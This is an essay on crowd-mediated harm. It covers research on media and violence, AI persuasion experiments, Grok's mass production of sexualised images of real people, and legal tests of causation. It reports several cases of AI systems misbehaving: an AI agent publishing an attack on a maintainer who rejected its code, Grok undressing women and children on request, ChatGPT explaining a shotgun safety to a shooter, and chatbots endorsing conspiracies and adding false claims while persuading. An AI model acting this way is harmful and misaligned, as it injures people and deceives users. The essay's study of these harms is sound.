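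The best-known case of media and mass violence is the radio station RTLM, which encouraged the killing of the Tutsi minority during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others. In a 2014 paper, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference in reception to attribute about 10% of the violence to the station, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Much of the effect was indirect, because militia violence also rose in villages next to those that could hear the broadcasts.

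The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. He examined who could hear the station, when it broadcast its worst messages and what perpetrators said in interviews, and concluded that radio mattered only in combination with the violence already under way. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since an effect of 10% leaves most of the killing to other causes. Rwanda is also a poor guide to how much violence a private speaker can cause. As Bursztyn and colleagues note, RTLM carried speeches by senior officials, including the prime minister, so listeners could take its message as government policy.

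### Germany's law on deleting hateful posts

If hostile posts cause violence, removing them should reduce it. Germany tested this with its 2017 Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. Platforms with more than two million German users faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove hateful content that users had reported.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first checked whether the law had changed what people saw, using software that scores how offensive a message is. Scores fell by 19% of the average among the Twitter users who had posted the most offensive material about refugees, but by only 5% among the AfD's followers.

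The researchers then compared municipalities before and after the law. Anti-refugee incidents fell by an extra 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers on Facebook. This is far below the 35% in the earlier German study, but that figure compares weeks of very high and very low hostility, whereas this one measures the effect of a partial clean-up over two years.

The municipal comparison only shows how some towns changed relative to others, so it cannot give a national total. To estimate that total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mixture of 21 other countries whose hate crime had followed the German trend before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the mixture. This estimate is less secure than the municipal one, because anything else that changed in Germany around the same time would also affect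 it, and countries record hate crime differently.

Attacks on refugees had been falling since 2016 as fewer people arrived, and even without the law they might have fallen most in the most hostile places. The researchers report, however, that attacks in more and less exposed municipalities had followed similar trends until the law came in, and that the number of refugees already living in each place did not explain the result.

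A national survey that questioned the same people before and after the law showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The fall in attacks by several people was also twice as large as the fall in attacks by one person. Both findings support Cowen's suggestion that social media helped people organise attacks. The law may have prevented some violence without making anyone less hostile. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say this does not settle whether it was a good law, because they could not measure any loss of free speech.

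### When violence comes first

Violence also causes hateful speech. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, examined 13 attacks by or against Muslims or Arabs in Western countries. They collected more than 150 million messages from Twitter and Reddit over 19 months. For each attack, they used the earlier pattern of messages to forecast what people would have posted without the attack, then compared the forecast with what people did post. Hateful speech tended to increase after an attack, especially messages that called for violence.

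This study did not test its combined results for statistical significance, as Scharwächter and Müller (2020) noted in *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* They examined 17 Islamist attacks between 2015 and 2017 and found that sudden bursts of the hashtag #stopislam followed the attacks more often than chance would predict. Their test uses only the timing of the bursts, so it shows that the connection is systematic but not how much hatred each attack added.

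Extremist forums do not all react to attacks in the same way. In *Triggered* (February 2026), de Kock and Hovy used seven years of posts to compare responses to 36 events, most of them far-right or misogynist attacks, on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the misogynist forum Incels, and r/News, a general news forum on Reddit. Nine events produced a significant response on Stormfront and nine on r/News, but only one did on Incels. Testing 36 events at the usual 5% standard would produce about two significant results by chance, so there is little sign that Incels reacted at all. The largest response followed a shooting in Oakland, when the number of people posting each day rose by 41% on Stormfront and by 129% on r/News. De Kock and Hovy measured activity and emotion, not hate speech, and most of the extra people on r/News may have been discussing the news.

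This reverse effect makes raw correlations between online hatred and violence unreliable, because some of the hatred is a reaction to earlier attacks. It could also create a cycle in which an attack leads to calls for revenge, one of which leads to another attack. None of these studies followed a whole cycle from one attack to the next.

### From averages to a single message

If Facebook did account for a tenth of the German incidents, it caused about 330 of them, but nobody can say which ones, because the estimate averages over thousands of posts and towns and doesn't identify individual posts or attackers. Only the study of Trump's golf days comes close to measuring the effect of one speaker's messages, and it is the least certain of the natural experiments. Trump was also a president with tens of millions of followers, and cable news channels discussed his tweets. A message from an ordinary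 user might have a much smaller effect or none.

Findings also differ on whether the extra attacks are carried out by individuals or groups. In Russia, the effect of VK was strongest for crimes with several perpetrators, and the German law reduced group attacks most. In the United States, Müller and Schwarz found that Twitter increased only crimes by a single perpetrator. The American result better fits a stranger who acts alone after hearing a public figure. The Russian and German results suggest that people who already wanted to attack used a platform to find one another. Deleting an inflammatory video might stop a lone attacker but would do less to stop a group, whose members could keep in touch by other means.

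The effects also depend heavily on existing prejudice. In the American study, Twitter use increased anti-Muslim hate crime only in counties where the Southern Poverty Law Center had identified at least one hate group. The Russian average likewise combines different effects in nationalist cities and in the rest. A fake video of an election clerk could therefore be far more dangerous in a county where many people already believe that officials rig elections, and an average across all counties would understate the risk to a clerk there.

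Even a good estimate for the right kind of county would not transfer easily to the clerk, because the victims in these studies belonged to ethnic or religious minorities, and many of the crimes were against property. An attacker who wants to hurt a refugee can choose among thousands of people, whereas an attacker who believes the video would target only the clerk. Violence against individual officials is also so rare that an outage study would need to cover an enormous number of officials to detect any change. Threats are common enough to study this way. If researchers could match the Capitol Police's cases to the senders' locations, they could test whether fewer threats came from places that had temporarily lost access to a platform.

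## What AI changes, from writing the message to the final act

The studies of Facebook, VK and Twitter used data from before generative AI became common. AI could raise the expected number of attacks on someone like the clerk by producing more accusations, spreading them further or making viewers more willing to act. It could also make it easier for people who are already hostile to do harm. Researchers have tested some of these effects on thousands of people, but others are still mostly predictions.

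### Cheaper messages

A language model can write an accusation in any style within seconds, and related tools imitate faces and voices. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. It also reports that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Terrorist groups use language models to write and translate propaganda, but so far on a small scale and with little visible effect.

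Messages have clearly become easier to produce. Whether this leads to more violence is less certain, because people's attention is limited. Suppose ten people use AI to make fakes of ten different clerks, and the five million people who would have watched one video now split evenly among the ten. The single video would have led to an expected 0.5 attacks on one clerk. Now each of the ten clerks faces an expected 0.05, and the total is still 0.5. People who debunk fakes can also use the same tools.

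A harassment wave needs a much smaller audience. A few hundred angry people in one town are enough to frighten a clerk, so ten accusations could start ten waves even if the total number of viewers stayed the same. AI also lets one person imitate a crowd, because it can produce many messages with little effort. A threat assessor, who judges how likely someone is to become violent, told the magazine Mother Jones about a perpetrator who used a chatbot to write threatening material quickly and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

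### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, spent about nine minutes discussing it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Across 19 models and 707 issues, participants in the average condition moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

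Tailoring the arguments to each person, a common worry, added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model, so a persuasive model doesn't have to come from a leading company.

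The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods themselves may not increase persuasion, because a model instructed to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If this carries over to accusations against individuals, a model arguing that the clerk is corrupt might add false charges its user never asked for.

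The number of claims also seems to explain why AI can beat skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading matters a great deal for an election a year away, but much less for a harassment wave, which may last only a few days.

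In these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

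The covert version had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the users in that group never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would still average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy.

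However, a crowd may form without anyone changing their mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic, while opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed.

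This second result is more relevant to the clerk. Many of the people who threatened her probably distrusted election officials before they saw the video, and AI would only have to turn that distrust into a message. But signing a petition is legal and respectable, and most people who would sign one would never threaten a stranger. The experiments show that AI can prompt easy political acts, but they do not measure its effect on harassment or violence, which researchers could hardly try to provoke.

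### Fake crowds

Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI could also supply the accounts that spread an accusation. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, work towards a common goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator might run thousands of these personas. Because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, a swarm could make a fringe accusation look like common knowledge.

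Most of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They document a more limited case, a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Neither is a self-directing swarm that finds a target and adapts its abuse to her replies.

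In the best-studied earlier operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run fake Twitter accounts in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of the operation's limits to its reliance on human labour, which AI would replace much more cheaply. But this would not necessarily win a wider audience, since the accounts may have reached mostly people who already wanted to read such material.

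A swarm could harass someone without needing an audience to join in. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to use thousands of personas to send tailored abuse to politicians, journalists and academics, some of whom might leave public life before anyone realized the critics were fake. To the clerk, this would look the same as abuse from 20,000 angry strangers. But the operator would direct every message, so it would be ordinary misuse by one person, and testers could measure how much a model helped. The harassment becomes crowd-mediated when real people see it and join in.

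### Sexualised images made with Grok

The best evidence that AI can increase the scale of a crowd's harm comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users can call on Grok in a public X thread, and it replies there. In December 2025, xAI let it edit photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

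Several groups tried to estimate how many of the images were sexual. The *New York Times*, where Conger and her colleagues work, used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered an earlier set of images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) later measured how much of the abuse continued after X restricted the feature.

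| Count | Period | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
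| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | About 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | About 3% |

The newspaper's share implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and the Center's implies just over three million images in all. The Center's total is higher, as expected, since it used a broader definition and a longer period. Both classified what a picture showed, which doesn't reveal whether the person in it had agreed. The Center also estimated, from 101 images in its sample, that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

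On 8 January, X limited image-making to paying users, and the next week it said Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. The restrictions on X probably account for much of the fall from about half of all images to 3%, though the later study also used a narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues still found abuse throughout the five weeks they studied. About 81% of the targets they recorded appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

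Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content but not closed it. The European Commission also began an investigation early in the year and had not finished it by December. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had sent the EU three annual reports on the risks of its service. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that the British MP Jess Asato has asked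 the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

In a statement quoted by TechSpot, X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treats the episode as many separate offences, which in one sense it was, since each user chose a victim and typed a request. The published estimates count images, not users, but even at 100 images per user, 1.8 million images would mean 18,000 users.

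It was also crowd-mediated harm, because xAI led these people to act without directing them, and closing any one account would barely have reduced the total. Users also influenced one another, because every request and result was public and each image showed others what they could ask for. Fontana and colleagues point out that someone who wanted such a picture used to need a suitable tool, a photograph of the victim, a private place to make the fake and a separate place to post it. Grok combined all of this in one public reply.

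The older method was also less reliable. People on the message board 4chan ask strangers to make these images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 16,876 requests there, three-quarters of them for images of non-celebrities, and could match only 22.6% of all requests to a response. An uplift study could measure how much more often a request succeeds with Grok, but it would miss the larger change, which was in how many people decided to ask.

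Grok's images are stronger evidence about AI than the persuasion experiments, because the harm happened outside a laboratory and AI's contribution is certain. They are weaker evidence about violence, because the counts leave out the threats that victims received and any attacks that followed. X greatly reduced the number of images by changing who could make them, which shows that a company can directly influence the size of a crowd.

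### An AI agent as the instigator

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who had turned down code it submitted. In the clerk's case a person picked the target and used AI to make the video, but an agent can find a grievance, write the accusation and publish it without anyone asking it to attack a particular person.

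If no user intended the harm, it was not misuse in the usual sense. A developer would more naturally treat it as misalignment, a category most safety frameworks reserve for much larger dangers. Either way, how much further harm Shambaugh faced depended on whether readers believed the post and what they chose to do about it. The incident shows that an agent can start this process, but one case is not enough to estimate how often agents do so or how often a crowd follows.

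### Private conversations with people close to violence

A chatbot can also be the speaker. In April 2026 Mother Jones put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people, far more than any broadcaster's. Stochastic terrorism usually involves one message to a large public, but a chatbot gives each person a different answer in private and can continue the conversation for months.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but company leaders decided that the risk was not "credible and imminent" and banned the account. After the attack, OpenAI found that the attacker had a second account. As of April 2026, the flagged conversations were not public, and it was unclear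 how the attacker had used the second account. The publicly known facts show that OpenAI had a warning, but not that ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

There were many other warnings. The attacker had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment and interest in violent material online. The police had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. OpenAI says it would report such an account to the police under its revised rules. Nobody can be sure that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

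More is known about ChatGPT's part in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. A local television station obtained the alleged attacker's conversations. He had asked about the legal fates of school shooters and when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before he began firing, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT explained. This was practical help, but its marginal effect is harder to judge. He could have found the same information in a manual or through a search engine, and the conversations do not show that the attack would not have happened without ChatGPT.

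Mother Jones interviewed five leading threat assessors, who said cases involving chatbots were increasing. One had seen about half a dozen recently, most of them involving possible workplace violence. He thought technical advice made insecure people feel powerful, and that chatbots were good at sustaining a delusion. Another assessor cautioned that individual cases do not prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. These interviews are useful early warnings, but the case files are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the chatbots contributed.

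Chatbots have so many users that some attackers will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on violence. If one person in ten million attacks strangers in a given year, 800 million users would include 80 attackers, and investigators might find disturbing conversations on many of their computers. To show that chatbots add to the total, researchers would have to find that similar people without access attack less often, or that attacks rise where access increases for reasons unrelated to violence.

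Unlike a broadcaster, a chatbot company can look for dangerous people in its audience, but this is difficult because attackers are rare. If a monitoring system caught 90% of those 80 attackers and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users, it would find 72 attackers and raise about 80,000 false alarms. Michael German, a former FBI agent quoted by Mother Jones, warns that this sort of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police sometimes fail to act on good reports. He still thinks companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

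Researchers can at least test what chatbots tell people who express extreme views. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) sent ten chatbots scripted messages on antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant themes and rated about 1,800 replies. Of the 180 replies from Gab.ai's Arya, 162 were high-risk, compared with one in 30 from the mainstream systems. The average risk of the mainstream systems' replies rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale between the start and end of a conversation. The worst replies more often endorsed conspiracy theories than called for violence, and chatbots designed as companions did worse than general-purpose ones.

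The test used researchers following a script, so it cannot show how the replies would affect a real user. Still, the replies make the small effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use less reassuring. In the covert persuasion experiment, the assistant had to wait for a natural opening to mention basic income. Someone obsessed with a grievance brings it up himself, perhaps every day, and may want the chatbot to agree with him. Even a large effect on one such person would hardly change an average over 3,160 ordinary users.

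There is still limited evidence that generative AI has transformed the terrorist threat as a whole. It makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but terrorists have generally preferred cheap, reliable methods, such as knives and vehicles, to new technology. People usually become terrorists slowly, through friends, groups and personal circumstances, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can automate this process. The rarity of known cases is evidence against a large rise in attacks. It is weaker evidence against a small rise, which would be hard to notice among so few attacks, and it has little bearing on harassment or fake sexual images, whose perpetrators need no ideology or plan.

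## Who causes a harm when many people act in between

Whether ChatGPT shares the blame for the shooting at Florida State University is a different question from whether chatbots make shootings more common. To assign blame, people look back at one harm and decide who should answer for it, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. The answers can differ. The man who made the video of the clerk is to blame for it even if he could have made it just as easily with nine other generators, in which case withholding the one he used would not have prevented the harm. A newspaper that accurately exposes a polluting factory may make an attack on the manager more likely without doing anything wrong.

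Lawyers and philosophers have worked mostly on blame, but lawmakers have borrowed some of their wording for AI. To see how the legal and philosophical tests work, suppose the clerk resigns after receiving the 400 threats, though any 100 would have made her resign. Suppose also that someone who watched the video later attacks her.

### Three tests of causation

Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The video-maker meets this test if nobody would have threatened the clerk without his video. But no single sender of a threat meets it, because the other 399 threats would have made her resign anyway. The test therefore has the odd result that 400 people frightened the clerk out of her job but none of them caused her to leave. The developer of the video generator doesn't meet the test either if the video-maker would otherwise have used a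 rival's product.

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that deals with such cases. Under his NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is a group of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. One sender's threat and any 99 of the others form such a set, because 100 threats are enough to force the clerk out. Without his threat, the other 99 in the set would not be enough, so he is a cause of her resignation. The same is true of everyone else who threatened her. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a similar rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In the Restatement's example, three people happen to lean on a car at the same moment and roll it off a cliff. Each of the three is a cause, even though any two would have been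 enough.

The generator is also a cause under Wright's test, because only things that really happened can belong to the set, and the video-maker did not use a rival's product. But the test counts a great many things as causes, including the company that supplied his electricity, and provides no way to rank them. It is also hard to apply to the attack. If each viewer had a one in ten million chance of attacking, the video and the public's distrust of officials were not sufficient for an attack, even together. The set becomes sufficient only if it includes whatever made this viewer decide to act, which may be unknown.

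In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew on how people ordinarily talk about causes to argue that when someone does harm freely, deliberately and knowing the relevant facts, people do not usually trace the harm back to whoever came before. On this view, the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation between the video and the attack, and the video-maker's decision breaks the chain between the developer and everything that followed. The clerk's decision to resign does not break the chain, because someone who leaves a job under threat has not chosen freely. Anthropic's guidance to Claude about distant causes relies on a similar intuition.

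It is less clear that the attacker knew the relevant facts. He knew that he was attacking a person, but he falsely believed that she had rigged an election, much as the gunman at the Washington pizzeria believed that he was rescuing children. The more an attacker's decision depended on a fabrication, the stronger the case for tracing the harm back to the fabricator. This argument would not apply if the footage had been real. Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be responsible for persuading someone to do wrong, or for giving him the opportunity, even if they did not cause the wrong in the strict sense, so the video-maker could still be responsible on those grounds.

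| Did this person cause the resignation? | But-for test | NESS test | Hart and Honoré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the generator | No, if a rival's product would have served | Yes | No, because the video-maker chose freely |
| Video-maker | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because the senders chose to threaten her but he had deceived them |
| One of the 400 people who sent threats | No | Yes | Yes, because the clerk did not leave freely |

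### Incitement, threats and remote help in American law

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about possible revenge at a filmed rally. Since then, as Amman and Meloy summarise the rule, speech has generally counted as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The video-maker's speech would probably not meet this test, because he told nobody to do anything and an attack with a 39% chance of happening at some point in the next year is not imminent. The clerk might well win a defamation case against him, since he knew that the footage was false, but her claim would be based on his lie rather than a stranger's violence.

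Unlike Amman and Meloy's definition of stochastic terrorism, the incitement rule does not depend on whether anyone attacks, so in that respect it suits rare events. A court judges what the speaker intended and what was likely when he spoke.

The people who threatened the clerk are easier to prosecute. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, frightening her so much that she cancelled some performances. The Court decided that prosecutors must show that the sender of a threat was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that his words would seem to threaten violence. They do not have to show that he planned to carry out the threat. Prosecutors could therefore charge many of the 400 people who threatened the clerk, but they would have no case against most of the other 19,600 senders.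 Because each defendant would be liable only for his own messages, nobody would be liable for the total volume.

Companies are further back in the causal chain. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against aiding and abetting terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The U.S. Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices agreed unanimously that the companies were not liable just because the group used their platforms and they did little to prevent it.

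A developer that knew only that some of its users made abusive videos could rely on similar reasoning. But the judgment interprets one anti-terrorism law and does not settle whether a company is liable for designing a product carelessly. A court might also consider it important that a generator makes the harmful material, whereas Twitter only carried it.

In each of these cases, liability depended partly on what the defendant knew or intended. Knowledge and intent matter much less for predicting harm than for deciding whom to punish.

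### One viewer among thousands

*Paroline* concerned a harm that thousands of people had caused without coordinating. Amy, as the courts called her, was eight and nine when her uncle abused her and made images of the abuse. She seemed to have recovered after therapy, but at 17 she learned that strangers were trading the images online. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 illegal images of children, two of which showed her. A federal law required offenders to pay victims the "full amount" of their losses, so Amy asked him for almost $3.4 million, nearly $3 million of it for lost income and the rest for treatment. Both sides agreed that she had not known who he was.

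The but-for test failed here for the same reason it failed for the clerk. Thousands of other people had viewed the images, so nobody could show that Amy's losses would have been smaller without Paroline. The trial court therefore ordered him to pay nothing. The appeals court instead held that every possessor was liable for all her losses from the trade in the images.

The Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, called rules like the one about the car a kind of legal fiction, because an act that was neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome did not strictly cause it. He thought the fiction was justified because without it, a person hurt by thousands of wrongdoers would get no compensation, even though a person hurt by only one would. But he thought making one man pay for the acts of thousands of strangers went too far. A court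 should instead order an amount that "comports with the defendant's relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses.

To find that amount, a judge can start with the victim's total losses from the trade. The judge then considers how many offenders courts have already convicted, how many more they are likely to convict, and how many probably exist. The judge also considers how many images of the victim the defendant had, whether he passed them on, and whether he had any connection with making them. The majority deliberately provided no formula for the award, which for someone like Paroline should be neither severe nor merely token.

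Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two other justices, thought any figure would be arbitrary. The law required the government to prove the loss that resulted from Paroline's own crime, and nobody had suggested a plausible way to do so. Courts that had awarded Amy less than her full losses had ordered offenders to pay anything from $50 to $530,000. Amy's own lawyers put Paroline's strictly proportional share at one part in 71,000, or $47. Roberts wanted to say openly that the law gave her nothing, so that Congress could fix it.

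Justice Sotomayor dissented for the opposite reason. She read "full amount" literally, and thought that when judges cannot divide a harm among several intentional wrongdoers, they have traditionally held each one liable for all of it. A rich defendant could pay in yearly instalments of about $56,000, so that other offenders' payments would reduce what he owed over time. She argued that on Roberts's reading, a child would lose her compensation because too many people had victimised her.

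Congress later wrote the majority's approach into law and added a minimum. Under the U.S. Code, a court now calculates the victim's full losses, then orders the offender to pay an amount that reflects his relative role, but at least $3,000. In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Assessments in child pornography cases*, Congress said it wanted every perpetrator who contributes to victims' anguish to compensate them. The minimum is about 64 times the $47 that Amy's lawyers calculated, so it cannot be an estimate of what one viewer added to her losses. It makes offenders acknowledge the victim and gets her some money, but more than 1,100 offenders would have to pay the minimum before Amy recovered $3.4 million.

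If a court applied the same approach to the clerk's case, the video-maker would owe the most because he made and distributed the footage, and someone who sent a single threat would owe much less. But the precedent is limited. In *Paroline*, the Court was interpreting one criminal statute and dividing responsibility among people who had all committed serious crimes. Most of the people who wrote to the clerk broke no law.

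### How close a model must be to the harm

California's SB 53 covers risks to which a frontier model will "materially contribute". The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define this phrase. It must allow for some human choices between the model and the harm, because the law's list of dangers includes a model that helps somebody create or release a weapon. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form in public sources other than AI models. This exclusion resembles the but-for test, because it removes cases where the user could easily have managed without the model. The clerk's case would fall outside the law anyway, because of the rule about a single incident and the list of dangerous behaviours.

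The EU's AI Act uses looser wording for a different purpose, incident reporting. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including a death, serious damage to a person's health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. A single death qualifies, and "indirectly" could cover cases where another person's decision comes between the system and the victim.

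If a viewer killed the clerk, the developer of a model covered by this duty might therefore have to report the death. This is uncertain because a generator that produces exactly what its user requested has not malfunctioned, and the definition leaves unclear whether misuse counts as an incident. The broad wording is easier to justify for reporting than for punishment, because a company loses only some time by filing an unnecessary report but may lose a great deal of money if it has to pay for a stranger's crime.

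New York's legislature tried to deal with the people in between explicitly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, had a clause about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm would count as the result of a developer's activities only if three conditions were met:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
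- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The final law dropped the clause. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. They follow California's wording on material contribution and single incidents and do not mention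 intervening actors. A related provision elsewhere in the amending bill lets a developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm.

Before the amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York's conditions as a narrower standard than California's. The amendment deleted those conditions, which could make it easier to count harm that passes through other people. But both versions of the act were limited to weapons and to AI systems acting without meaningful human involvement, so neither would have covered the clerk.

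The deleted clause is still worth applying to her case, because lawmakers have seldom spelled out when an AI developer should answer for other people's choices. The generator was arguably a substantial factor in the threats, and the developer could have blocked requests to show real officials committing crimes. Whether the attack was a probable consequence depends on how the attack is described. Nobody could have foreseen that this viewer would attack this clerk, and a 39% chance of an attack is less than even. But if ten similar videos each led to an expected 0.5 attacks, the chance of at least one attack would be over 99%. The clause did not specify whether to assess the probability of harm to one victim or to any of them, which could decide a case about crowd-mediated harm.

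### Acts that seem to make no difference

A person who sent one of the 20,000 hostile messages might say that the clerk would have been just as miserable without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn adds too little pain for the victim to notice, but by the end the victim is in agony. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

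Parfit found it absurd to think that the torturers had become innocent by rearranging the work. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone. By the same reasoning, a sender in a harassment wave who knows that thousands of others are writing to the clerk cannot excuse himself by pointing out how little he added.

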